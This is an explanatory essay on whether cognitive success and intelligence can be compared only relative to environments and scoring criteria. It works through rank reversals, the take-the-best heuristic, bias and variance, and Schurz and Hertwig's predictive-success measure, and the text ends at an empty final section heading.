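# Whether cognitive success depends on environment and criteria, and what this means for comparing minds

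## What it means to say that cognitive success is relative

Cognitive success is success at tasks that require perceiving, remembering, learning, reasoning or choosing. Teachers judge it when they mark pupils' work, biologists when they compare crows with monkeys, and engineers when they report that a program plays better chess than any person. Researchers disagree about whether such judgements can hold outright or only for a particular environment and way of scoring. They also have no agreed definition of intelligence, the word most of them use for the capacity behind the success. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, examines six candidate definitions, which equate intelligence with IQ-test results, complex problem solving, gaining reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, or prediction. A subject could rank ahead of others under one definition and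 behind them under another.

### Terms

An environment is the set of situations a subject faces, including what it can perceive, do and gain there. For a taxi driver, it includes the streets, the traffic, the fares and any navigation device in the car. A task is a particular piece of work within an environment, such as getting a passenger to the station. A criterion is a rule for scoring behaviour, such as by the average journey time, the fuel burnt, the number of complaints, or the single worst journey of the year.

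Environment and criterion are easy to confuse because computer models of learning often treat reward as an outside input, like sights and sounds. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that an environment does not "give" rewards; some of its states are more favourable than others relative to the agent's goals. For example, a farmer counts a week of rain as a gain and a roofer in the same town does not, because their goals differ.

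A small change in a criterion can matter as much as a large one. Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, score a prediction as the highest attainable score minus a loss that grows with the distance between the predicted and observed values. If tomorrow's mean temperature must lie between −20°C and +40°C, and the loss is the plain difference in degrees, a perfect forecast scores 60. They hold that the squared distance is the right loss for some tasks, such as stating the probability of rain. Suppose one forecaster misses the temperature by 3 degrees on each of two days, while another is exactly right on the first day and misses by 5 on the second. The second forecaster does better by plain differences, with a total loss of 5 against 6, but worse by squared differences, with 25 against 18. Schurz and Hertwig admit that intuition can influence such details, and they expect robust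 results to hold under most changes of scoring rule.

Performance is what a subject achieves on a task under the conditions of the test. Competence is the underlying capacity to meet the task's standard under favourable conditions. A pianist with frozen fingers plays badly but has not forgotten the sonata. Performance and competence are much harder to tell apart when the subject is an animal or a machine. Weighting is the importance someone gives each environment or task when combining several scores into one number. A school that counts every subject equally has chosen a weighting, just as it would by counting mathematics double.

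### A worked example

Suppose that three subjects, A, B and C, each work in three environments and receive a score out of 100 in each.

| Subject | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 63.3 | 74 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 | 68 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 65 | 78.3 | 85 | 65 |

With equal weights, B beats A. With most of the weight on the first environment, A beats B. If only the worst result counts, B is ahead again, by 20 points. A rank reversal occurs when a change of environment or criterion changes which of two subjects scores higher. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are nonnegative and add up to 1. A leads B by 20 points in the first environment and trails by 10 and 20 in the others, so A wins overall exactly when 20*w*₁ is greater than 10*w*₂ + 20*w*₃. If the second and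 third environments have equal weight, A takes the lead when *w*₁ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

The choice of units can also weight the environments without anyone noticing. If an examiner marks the first environment out of 200 instead of 100 and then adds up the raw marks, A has 280 and B has 270, so A wins even though no one mentioned a weighting. Counting wins instead of adding marks avoids this problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) uses a more elaborate version of this idea, treating environments as voters who elect the more intelligent agent. It compares the agents of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose measure of universal intelligence combines results over all computable environments. In a simple majority vote among the three environments above, B beats A by two to one, whatever the units. But a vote ignores the size of each win, and its result still depends on which environments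 have a vote.

C beats both A and B under every weighting. It outscores A by 5, 15 and 25 points and B by 25, 5 and 5, and a weighted average of positive margins is always positive. Its worst result is also better than either rival's worst. One subject dominates another in this way when it scores at least as high in every environment and on every criterion considered, and higher in at least one.

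The word "considered" matters in that definition, because dominance is a strong result about a stated list of environments and criteria but guarantees nothing about an item outside the list. If we add a fourth environment in which A scores 80, B scores 50 and C scores 20, A leads under equal weights with 67.5, ahead of C with 63.75 and B with 62.5. By worst result, the order is B, A, C. A new criterion could also end C's dominance, for instance if C needed a day for answers that A gives in a second.

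### Three claims that often run together

People who call cognitive success relative may mean only that it is always measured in some environment and by some criterion. They may also mean that rankings of minds reverse when the environment or the criterion changes. Or they may mean that no choice of environments and criteria is better justified than any other. Writers often infer the second claim from the first, or the third from the second, but neither inference is valid.

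C's record already shows that a score can be relative to a particular task without rankings reversing between tasks. The writer Kevin Kelly argued on his site The Technium that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting both accurately and hard, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. One person can therefore be clearly better than another at something that takes many different abilities.

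*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is an April Fools' joke that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human. The supposed proof is that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any machine will surely be larger than a human on some of these measures and smaller on others. The argument fails because a container ship is larger than a human on all of them.

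The joke shows only that a form of inference is invalid. Height, weight and volume tend to rise together in bodies, and whether cognitive abilities do so across very different kinds of mind is an empirical question. A commenter on Felten's post raised a related doubt, arguing that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder but nobody has as firm a list for intelligence. Without such a list, we can still show that one mind dominates another on the abilities tested, but not in intelligence as a whole.

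Reversals do occur, and some are large. *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) compared children who work in Indian markets with children who only attend school. The schoolchildren were more accurate on simple abstract problems, but more than a third of the working children solved an applied market problem that only 1% of the schoolchildren could solve. Nearly all of the 1,436 working children surveyed in Kolkata and Delhi used complex arithmetic effectively at work. The schoolchildren relied on slow written calculations and could not combine different operations. Banerjee told MIT News that working children who also attend school underperform there despite being extraordinarily good at mental arithmetic. A teacher who saw only their written work could record their performance accurately and still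 underestimate their competence.

A subject's success also depends on its rivals, which are part of its environment. In *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, Wakeling and Bak (2001) had 251 simple neural networks play a game in which each player picks one of two sides and those on the less popular side score a point. A single network that could remember the last three rounds, playing against 250 that could remember two, chose the less popular side about 99.8% of the time. In another run, the networks' memories ranged evenly from one round to eight, and none chose correctly even 50% of the time, so a network with a memory of three rounds would have done better by tossing a coin. Networks with the same information tend to make the same choice, which helps make that side the more popular one.

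From results like these, Wakeling and Bak conclude that intelligence exists only in the context of a surrounding environment. They say it is impossible to answer whether Albert Einstein or the polar explorer Ernest Shackleton was more intelligent, because each succeeded in his own way of life and no measure other than such success is truly satisfactory. This goes beyond what the simulation supports. It shows that a player's success rate depends on the other players, but not that all ways of choosing those players, or of counting success, are equally good. Wakeling and Bak do not quite believe that themselves, since they recommend asking how good a system is at what it is meant to do, and there is a reason to choose that criterion over others.

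Reasons of this sort are common. A hospital that must choose between A and B as an anaesthetist should look at the worst result, because a good average does not help a patient who dies. The organiser of a puzzle contest may care only about the first environment. The hospital and the organiser rank A and B differently, and each has a better justification for its own criterion than for the other's. Some choices are always bad, such as picking the environments after seeing the scores. Schurz and Hertwig rule out a version of this by requiring that a method be judged on the range of problems set by its purposes across all users, so that nobody can raise its score by keeping only the easy problems.

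Someone who thinks no choice of criterion is better justified than another can reply that each of these reasons appeals to a further standard, such as the value of safety, which also needs justification. An argument with the same structure appears in the debate over relativism about knowledge, which concerns what justifies a belief rather than what earns a test score. Kusch, in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, distinguishes the idea that anyone who ranks standards must rely on some standard from the much stronger idea that all standards are equally correct. He reports that most avowed relativists reject the stronger idea, which leaves them free to criticise other cultures and learn from them. Ashton (2019), in *Rethinking Epistemic Relativism*, holds that relativism properly implies that there is no neutral ranking of standards, and notes that many critics instead attack the idea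 that all standards are equally correct. A reader can therefore accept that there is no neutral way to choose a criterion without accepting that all criteria are equally good.

Anyone can reverse any ranking by inventing a criterion, such as 100 points minus the number of correct answers. If that rule is as well justified as counting the correct answers, C no longer dominates anybody, and the Indian children's results are no more informative than a reversal produced by subtraction. Reversals are interesting only because some environments and criteria deserve more attention than others.

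### Relative and subjective

If "successful" is short for "successful in this environment by this criterion", it works like "fits" when we talk about a key. We can't say how well a key fits without naming a lock, but once we name one, the fit is an objective fact. Two people who disagree about whether the key turns in that lock can find out by trying it.

Philosophers call something relative when it holds only in relation to something else, which need not be a person's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* gives the measurement of temperature, which depends on the scale, as one example, and remarks that this harmless case normally plays no part in philosophical disputes. Relativists have made truth or value depend on individual viewpoints, but also on historical periods, cultures and conceptual schemes.

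A judgment of cognitive success is subjective if two judges can disagree about the same subject, in the same environment and by the same criterion, without either making a mistake. At least one definition of intelligence is subjective in this sense. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) makes an entity's intelligence depend strictly on a chosen observer, who judges how well the entity survives in the environment considered. A human observer finds a swinging pendulum unintelligent because they can easily imagine stopping or destroying it, but an observer with very limited capabilities might reach an unusual verdict. The result of the market test in Kolkata and Delhi does not depend on the judge in this way. The choice of problems may reflect an interest in trade, but the share of children who solved them is the same whoever counts.

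Objective relativity can still go too far to be useful. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) considers what follows if intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, as with Otto, a man who relies on a notebook to reach his goals. One can count how often he reaches them with and without the notebook. But if every change of context, however small, creates a new possessor of intelligence, and changing the measure changes the context, then no possessor ever takes a second test. Rankings could never reverse, because a reversal requires the same two subjects before and after. Comparison therefore needs a rule about which changes leave the subject the same, and the paper allows that some properties can change without creating a new subject.

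### Five views

Five views differ over how much of this relativity remains once one has chosen environments and criteria with care.

- Ecological rationality is the view that a way of thinking is good to the degree that it suits the structure of its environment, so that success is a fit between a mind, its surroundings and its goals.
- The predictive view, which Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, defends, is that purposes differ but cognitive success, at bottom successful prediction, is useful for almost all of them and can serve as a common measure.
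- Universal intelligence is a single number, the reward an agent can expect over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more.
- The human-range view takes the abilities that people have as the reference and asks how much of that range another system covers.
- The profile view keeps separate scores for separate abilities and declines to combine them into a total.

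## Success as a fit between a mind, its environment and its goals

Supporters of ecological rationality agree that some ways of thinking are better than others, but they hold that ways of thinking can be compared only for a specified environment. A related view in philosophy is that the thinker's goals must be specified too.

### Perceptual worlds and scissors

In the early twentieth century the biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, which he called its *Umwelt*. In his best-known example, a female tick waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which mammals give off through their skin, and then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a bare patch and begins to feed. Colours and birdsong play no part in her life. She would score zero on a colour test, but she never faces that task. This is a good reason to choose tests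 with the animal's senses in mind. Zoologists can still compare species, for example by counting how many smells a tick and a dog each respond to.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon similarly thought that human rationality depends on both the person and the environment. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) quotes his comparison of rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and the person's computing abilities as the other. Simon thought people often "satisfice", which means taking the first option that is good enough. A house buyer who satisfices sets a standard and takes the first house that meets it. Whether the standard is sensible depends on the market as well as the buyer, because a standard that works in a slow market may leave the buyer with nothing in a fast one.

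Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and colleagues built the research programme of ecological rationality on this idea. They study heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information, to find out where each one works. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, gives two reasons for judging heuristics this way. First, any method can succeed once by luck, so its record over many similar problems is more informative. Second, the best-known heuristics all do well in some environments and badly in others, so it makes little sense to call one rational or irrational outright. A heuristic that fails in a laboratory may still be a good one, unless it often fails in the conditions for which its supporters recommend it.

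### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things has more of some quantity. Suppose someone in 1996 has to say whether Hamburg or Heidelberg has more inhabitants and doesn't know the figures. They do know some cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population, and they rank these by validity. A cue's validity is how often the city with the feature is larger, among all pairs of cities where only one has it. The person then proceeds as follows.

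1. If they have heard of only one of the cities, they choose that one, and if they have heard of neither, they guess. They have heard of both, so they turn to the cues.
2. The best cue is being the national capital, with a validity of 100%. Neither city is the capital, so they move on.
3. The next cue is having hosted an exposition, with a validity of 91%. They don't know whether either city has, so they move on again.
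4. The next cue is having a football team in the top league, with a validity of 87%. Hamburg has one and Heidelberg does not, so they stop and answer "Hamburg".

The answer is right, and no later cue can change it. The person would give the same answer even if they knew that Heidelberg had a university and were unsure whether Hamburg did. The capital cue is valid but rarely useful. It settles only about 2% of the questions, because Berlin appears in just 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs among Germany's 83 largest cities.

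Gigerenzer and Goldstein entered take-the-best in a computer tournament on these 3,403 questions. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew between 0% and 100% of nine facts about each city they recognised. The German cities that the simulated people recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons, as was true for 26 Chicago undergraduates in a pilot study.

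Five of the rival methods use every cue. Tallying counts the cues in a city's favour, and weighted tallying multiplies each of them by its validity. Two linear models also subtract points for features a city lacks, one with equal weights and one with weights based on validity. Multiple regression uses weights that account for overlap between cues, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein set those weights using the true populations. They also tested two simpler variants of take-the-best, "minimalist", which tries cues in random order, and "take-the-last", which starts with the cue that settled the previous question.

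| Method | Correct, average over all levels of knowledge | Correct when all facts about recognised cities are known |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Weighted tallying | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Tallying | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Minimalist | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Take-the-last | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Weighted linear model | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Equal-weight linear model | 62.1% | 62.2% |

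Take-the-best tied for first place in average accuracy, although it looked up only 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information about each pair. Regression was slightly more accurate when the simulated people knew all the facts. Gigerenzer and Goldstein counted speed as well as accuracy and named take-the-best the winner, but someone who cared only about accuracy with full information would have chosen regression.

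These figures support using few cues more strongly than they support ranking them, since a random order lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. The weights also had little to do with the linear models' poor results. People know many unfavourable facts about the cities they recognise, so these models often chose a city the person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made the models choose the recognised city, as take-the-best does, the whole difference disappeared.

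Ignorance can even help people who rely on recognition. A simulated person who recognises half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use recognition on about half the questions and gets 80% of those right. Guessing on the rest gives 50%, for a total of 65%. Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else has to guess every time and scores 50%. The advantage exists only because people tend to hear more about large cities than about small ones.

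The tournament also produced an accidental rank reversal. In an early run, Gigerenzer and Goldstein paired the largest city with all the others, then the next largest, and so on. Take-the-last won by about 10 percentage points, because a cue that favoured the large city in one question would probably favour it in the next. When they shuffled the questions, keeping the same cities and facts, take-the-last fell behind take-the-best.

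### When ignoring cues costs nothing

Suppose that four cues add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points to a city's score, and that the city with more points is always the larger. Each weight is greater than the sum of the weights after it, so a city with only the first feature scores 8, while one with only the other three scores 7. When two cities first differ on a cue, the city with the feature therefore gains more points there than it can lose on the later cues. Take-the-best chooses that city, so it always picks the larger one, and looking up the remaining cues would not improve its choice.

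With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is no longer true. A city with only the first feature scores 4 and a city with only the second and third scores 5, but take-the-best still chooses the first city. Four yes-or-no features allow 120 pairs of different records, and take-the-best picks the lower total in only 3 of them. With equal weights, it does so in 9. How much these mistakes matter in practice depends on how often such pairs occur in the environment.

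### Why a simpler method can predict better

Weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1 explain how take-the-best can equal a method that uses every cue, but not how it could do better. For that, we have to consider someone who doesn't know the weights and must learn from a limited sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

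If a method learns separately from many samples of the same size, its bias is the difference between the truth and the average of what it learns. Its variance is how much its conclusions change from one sample to another, and noise is random variation that no method can predict. A flexible method can represent almost any pattern, so it tends to have little bias, but it also learns chance patterns in its sample, which raises its variance.

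Suppose a flexible method has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9, while a simple one has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Leaving noise aside, expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so their errors are 9 and 5, and the simple method predicts better. If nine times as much data cuts each variance to a ninth, the errors become 1 and about 4.1, and the flexible method predicts better. The ranking reverses because the environment offers more experience to learn from, even though the methods are the same.

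Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 observations. More complex curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted new observations best. They then invented a location whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. There, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true shape.

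Take-the-best has a similar advantage with real data. Over 20 data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates, it predicted new cases better than regression, although regression fitted the known cases better. It looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. On the city problem, when methods were tested only on cities not used in training, take-the-best also beat more complex learning methods, including a nearest-neighbour classifier and decision trees, at every sample size. An earlier test had put complex methods ahead for large samples because it included the training cities, which those methods fitted well.

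An account of fit is useful only if it lets us predict which method will win, and ecological rationality has a mixed record of doing this. Early research found that tallying tends to beat regression when the cues predict the outcome only moderately, when there are at most ten cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. Take-the-best is harder to predict, because a rival can do better even in an environment whose structure seems to favour it. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a variant that allows for overlap when ranking the cues. In an artificial environment with unrelated cues and weights in the pattern 8, 4, 2, 1, take-the-best had no bias but still lost because its variance was higher. It won in another artificial environment, where every cue was as closely related to the outcome as possible but some separated more pairs than others.

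The learner also needs useful feedback. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish "kind" environments, where feedback is complete and prompt, from "wicked" ones, where it is delayed, missing or misleading. A person who has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back will not find out whether that meal was typical. Bhui and colleagues connect the need for fit with the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method is best in all possible environments.

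### What the reasoner wants

So far the criterion has been correct prediction, but people also reason for other purposes. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) distinguishes theories that judge reasoning by its consistency with a standard, such as logic, from theories that judge it by how well it achieves goals. In Peter Wason's card task, the same behaviour can fail under one kind of theory and pass under the other. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the A and the 7 can prove the rule false, but many people turn over the A and the 4.

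Choosing the 4 is a mistake by the standard of logic. As Pothos and Pleskac explain, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed in 1994 that the choice makes sense if the goal is to reduce uncertainty. Suppose you want to know whether a rarely served dish makes people ill. Asking a few sick people what they ate is more informative than questioning everyone who is well, since most healthy people won't have eaten the dish. People who choose the 4 may be applying a good everyday habit to a puzzle that calls for a different approach.

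The philosopher Stephen Stich made the most radical case for judging reasoning by goals in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He argued that we can't settle which reasoning is good by consulting our ordinary idea of rationality. We inherited that idea from our culture, other cultures may have different ones, and it is unclear why anyone should care about satisfying ours. He also doubted that most people would value true beliefs for their own sake once they understood what truth involves. In his view, a belief is true or false only under some way of matching states of mind to states of the world. The usual way is one of many, and another might serve a person better.

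Stich added that true beliefs can be harmful. A traveller who correctly remembers when his plane leaves, catches it and dies in a crash would have been better off remembering the wrong time. Stich concluded that we should judge a way of reasoning by how well it brings about what its user values. On this view, two people with different values can each reason well by a method that would serve the other badly. Thorstad notes that Stich also lets societies differ in how they interpret truth.

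The traveller's case is weak support for Stich because it concerns one flight, and a single outcome is little evidence of how well a method works. A habit of misremembering departure times would make people miss many flights for each crash it saved them from. Schurz and Hertwig answer more generally that successful prediction is useful for almost any purpose, so different values need not lead to different standards. Even if Stich is right, success is relative but not subjective, since people can be wrong about whether their reasoning helps them get what they value.

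Studies of the Kpelle people of Liberia by Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and colleagues show how a difference in criteria can look like a difference in ability. The researchers presented 20 familiar objects from four categories, such as foods and tools, and asked people to group the ones that belonged together, expecting four piles. Many adults instead paired objects by use, such as a knife with the orange it cuts. Glick reported that they said a wise man would do it this way. When an experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects into the four expected categories.

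Glick's story is an anecdote rather than a controlled experiment, but it is enough to show that a low score for sorting by category need not mean an inability to do so. The Kpelle adults could sort by category but thought it would be foolish. Their own criterion was also reasonable, since a cook wants the knife near the orange, even if a shopkeeper wants all the knives on one shelf. Researchers can still compare the ability of Kpelle farmers and American students to sort by category by explicitly asking both groups to do it.

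### Agents in contexts

*Extended Intelligence* treats intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and ascribes it to an agent together with its context. The argument starts with a battery, a wire and a socket. No one or two of these are disposed to light a bulb, so the disposition belongs to all three together. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. Even without it, he can eventually find a museum in Manhattan because the streets form a grid. Someone with the same illness who loses his phone in the woods can only wander at random. The ability to find the way therefore belongs to the man along with his notebook and the streets.

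But a disposition can depend on something outside its owner. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, and nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant. *Extended Intelligence* calls this problem "profound" and answers it with the rule that a part of the context belongs to the intelligent system only if it matters for a particular type of task. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so the rule excludes oxygen but keeps his notebook. The paper acknowledges that the rule would also exclude Otto, who is present in all his tasks, and avoids this by assuming from the start that there is an agent.

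*Extended Intelligence* addresses the worry that nobody could compare two intelligences if every change of context created a new owner of intelligence. It uses an analogy to the line *y* = *mx* + *b*. Changing *x* moves us along the same line, but changing *m* or *b* gives us a different line. Likewise, some features of a context can change without creating a new system, while changes to others create a new one.

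This reply shows that the view can allow comparisons, but not which ones. The paper takes no position on which features are variables, and accepts that its view is consistent with all of them being parameters. If they all are, the original worry still applies in full. The account needs a reason for where it divides variables from parameters.

Thorstad faces a similar demand from the philosopher Jennifer Carr, who objected that theories which adjust their standards to human limits have no principled way to excuse a small memory but not overconfidence. Thorstad replies that anyone judging a person's thinking should treat their cognitive architecture as fixed, meaning the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is one of these features, but overconfidence is not, because the same architecture allows better ways of thinking.

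The purpose of a comparison can also determine which contexts to compare and which to average over. A doctor who wants to know whether notebooks help patients find their way should compare trips with and without a notebook. She can spread both kinds of trip over mornings and evenings and average the results. Someone studying whether tiredness affects patients would have good reason to divide the same trips by time of day instead.

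*Extended Intelligence* also holds that intelligences are incommensurable, but only in the sense that there is no single ranking over all agents, contexts and tasks, because someone would have to choose how to weight them. Its example is Fred, a prehistoric master of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred is far more skilled than his rivals, but George produces better tools with less effort. It isn't useful to ask which of them is more intelligent, but we can still say who makes the better tools in his own surroundings. The paper allows comparisons of this kind, as well as rankings on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed context.

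The account also leaves out advantages that a person keeps from one context to the next. According to one of the paper's footnotes, a healthy person lost in the same woods could learn to navigate by bent twigs and the angle of the sun. That person would also do better than Otto in Manhattan, with or without a notebook. Because the advantage stays with the person, it makes sense to ascribe it to them, even though we can observe it only in some context.

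## Predictive success as a measure shared by all purposes

Schurz and Hertwig believe that skill at prediction carries over from one purpose to another, much as a healthy person keeps their advantage over Otto both in Manhattan and in the woods. Cooks, clerks and pilots want different things, but they all have to predict which option will get them what they want. If this is right, we can score a way of thinking by how well it predicts, without first asking what its user wants.

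### Why almost everyone needs to predict

Schurz argued in 2014 that choosing between actions means comparing their expected payoffs, and that those expectations are predictions. A taxi driver deciding whether to wait at the station, for example, has to predict how many passengers will arrive and how fast the queue of taxis will move. People who predict such things more accurately will usually choose better, whatever they count as a payoff. Schurz and Hertwig call this shared need for accurate prediction the purpose-invariant core of rationality.

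They use "prediction" broadly, to include guesses about what caused a past event and about how good an option will turn out to be. Suppose two websites offer rival methods for choosing a car. To claim that one method suits men in their twenties better is to predict that those who use it will be more satisfied with their cars than those who use the other. Researchers can check this by asking both groups.

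Cognitive success in this sense differs from doing the right thing. Even a vegetarian who thinks nobody should use knowledge of the best temperature for roasting meat can regard it as useful knowledge. Schurz and Hertwig accept that the usefulness of prediction doesn't by itself show that anyone ought to predict well. To close this gap, they assume that helping people reach their goals is generally good. They admit that this is a moral intuition but consider it harmless.

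A person can be consistent and still predict badly. For example, a woman might think a fair die has a 50% chance of landing on six, and take either side of that bet at even odds. She passes the usual test of consistency for degrees of belief, because nobody can get her to accept a set of bets that loses money however the die lands. But everyone bets against the six, so she loses two-thirds of her stake per roll on average.

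### The formula

Schurz and Hertwig measure the success of a method as follows:

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability

Applicability is the share of the intended targets for which the method gives a prediction, and the intended targets are all the things its users want it to predict. Ecological validity is the average score of the predictions it does give, and the score is again the highest attainable one minus a loss. When we multiply the two factors, the number of predictions cancels out:

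(sum of scores ÷ predictions made) × (predictions made ÷ intended targets) = sum of scores ÷ intended targets

Suppose a correct diagnosis earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. A doctor who diagnoses only 20 of her 100 patients, and gets 19 right, has a validity of 0.95 and an applicability of 0.2, so her success is their product, 0.19. A colleague who diagnoses all 100 and gets 60 right has a success of 0.6. Under this rule, giving no diagnosis earns the same as giving a wrong one. Patients who would suffer more from the wrong treatment than from none have a reason to prefer a different rule.

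Increasing validity tends to reduce applicability, and vice versa. A forecaster can raise her validity by answering only easy questions, or her applicability by guessing at hard ones. Classical logic is an extreme case. It never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so its validity is 1, but it needs rules without exceptions, so it has few interesting applications outside mathematics.

### Reasoning from rules that have exceptions

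Most everyday rules have exceptions. Birds normally fly, but penguins don't. Schurz and Hertwig compare four systems for reasoning from such rules, called O, P, Z and QC. Suppose we know that 95% of birds fly and that 95% have wings.

- System O draws only conclusions that are at least as probable as the least probable premise behind them. It can conclude that birds that are either male or not male fly, which is hardly news.
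- System P also concludes that birds with wings fly. It adds up the uncertainties of its two premises, 5% and 5%, and gives this conclusion a probability of 90%.
- System Z also concludes that male birds fly, because it assumes by default that sex makes no difference to flying.
- System QC reasons as if there were no exceptions, so it also concludes that things that don't fly aren't birds.

QC's extra conclusion is risky. In a park with five tortoises and 100 birds, five of which can't fly, half of the animals that can't fly are birds.

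In 2012 Schurz and Paul Thorn tested the systems in simulated environments with four yes-or-no features and randomly generated probabilities. They gave each system four randomly chosen rules, each with a probability of at least 0.7. Each system then derived as many of the 460 other possible rules as it could and predicted their probabilities. They measured each prediction by its advantage over guessing, so a perfect prediction scored 1 and a guess averaged 0.

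| System | Ecological validity | Applicability | Cognitive success | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.92 | 1.0% | 0.009 | 4.6 |
| P | 0.82 | 1.4% | 0.011 | 5.2 |
| Z | 0.47 | 10.5% | 0.049 | 22.5 |
| QC | 0.08 | 22.9% | 0.018 | 8.5 |

Validity falls from O to QC while applicability rises, and the product of the two is highest for Z. Each system also draws the conclusions of the one before it, so we can calculate how its additional conclusions change the score. Z answers about 42 more questions than P and scores 17.3 points more, or 0.4 per additional question. QC answers about 57 more than Z and scores 14 points less. If QC assigns the same probabilities as Z to the conclusions they share, its additional predictions are worse than guesses.

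Schurz and Thorn repeated the comparison with three other scoring rules and got the same order each time, for validity, applicability and success. The environment matters more than the scoring rule. In later work, they found that Z is best where entropy is not low, meaning that probability is not concentrated on a few of the possible cases. Schurz and Hertwig leave tests in natural environments to future research.

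### A football competition

Their other example uses real forecasts from a Monash University competition in which people predict the results of Australian Football League matches. The data cover 1,071 participants and 1,514 matches over the eight seasons from 2005 to 2012. Schurz and Hertwig compare the five most successful participants with two methods that only use other people's predictions. One is again called take-the-best, but here it copies the forecaster with the best record so far among those who made predictions in that round. The other, success-weighting, combines all the predictions and gives more weight to people with better records.

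The last column of the table shows what happens if a match without a tip earns nothing.

| Predictor | Matches predicted | Ecological validity | Reported success | Success if no tip earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-weighting | 100% | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.58 |
| Take-the-best | 100% | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.58 |
| Forecaster 1 | 39% | 0.640 | 0.554 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster 2 | 27% | 0.637 | 0.536 | 0.17 |
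| Forecaster 3 | 13% | 0.666 | 0.521 | 0.09 |
| Forecaster 4 | 12% | 0.676 | 0.521 | 0.08 |
| Forecaster 5 | 13% | 0.658 | 0.520 | 0.09 |

Forecaster 4 has the highest validity and success-weighting the second lowest, yet success-weighting comes first because it predicts every match. However, the reported figures for the five people don't follow from the formula. Forecaster 4's success should be 0.12 × 0.676, or 0.08, instead of 0.521. For predictions of this kind, Schurz and Hertwig's scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and they mention no points for abstaining. But all five figures fit if each abstention earns about half a point. For Forecaster 4:

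0.12 × 0.676 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.521

Giving half a point for a missing tip is defensible, because a coin toss would earn roughly the same. It also matches the simulation of the four reasoning systems, where silence and guessing both earn zero on average. In another tournament between strategies for choosing lotteries, Schurz and Hertwig had undecided strategies choose at random, but there they set applicability to 100%. If they had done the same for football, the forecasters' validity would have equalled their success, and Forecaster 4 would no longer have had the highest validity.

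With no credit for abstaining, success-weighting still comes out ahead, by a much larger margin, but the five people chosen might change. Someone who predicted 90% of the matches and got 52% of those right would score 0.518 under the half-point rule and just miss the list. Without that credit they would score 0.47, nearly twice Forecaster 1's score.

If the rule were slightly more generous and gave more than about 0.54 for an abstention, Forecaster 1 would overtake success-weighting. Such a rule could be justified, because people with no opinion about a match can always back the home team. One of the automatic tippers that Monash University describes allows for home advantage. If home teams won 55% of the time and each abstention earned 0.55, Forecaster 1 would win by 0.585 to 0.579.

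It is also unclear whether these people were abstaining. Thirteen per cent of the matches is about one season in eight, 27% is about two and 39% about three, so they may have entered in some years and not in others. If a person joined in 2012, it is strange to count the 2005 matches among those they were trying to predict. If we leave such matches out, applicability is 100% for everyone and Forecaster 4 comes first. But then the forecasters have tipped different matches, some perhaps easier than others, and a fair comparison would set each forecaster against success-weighting over the same seasons.

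### Choosing a method in a changing environment

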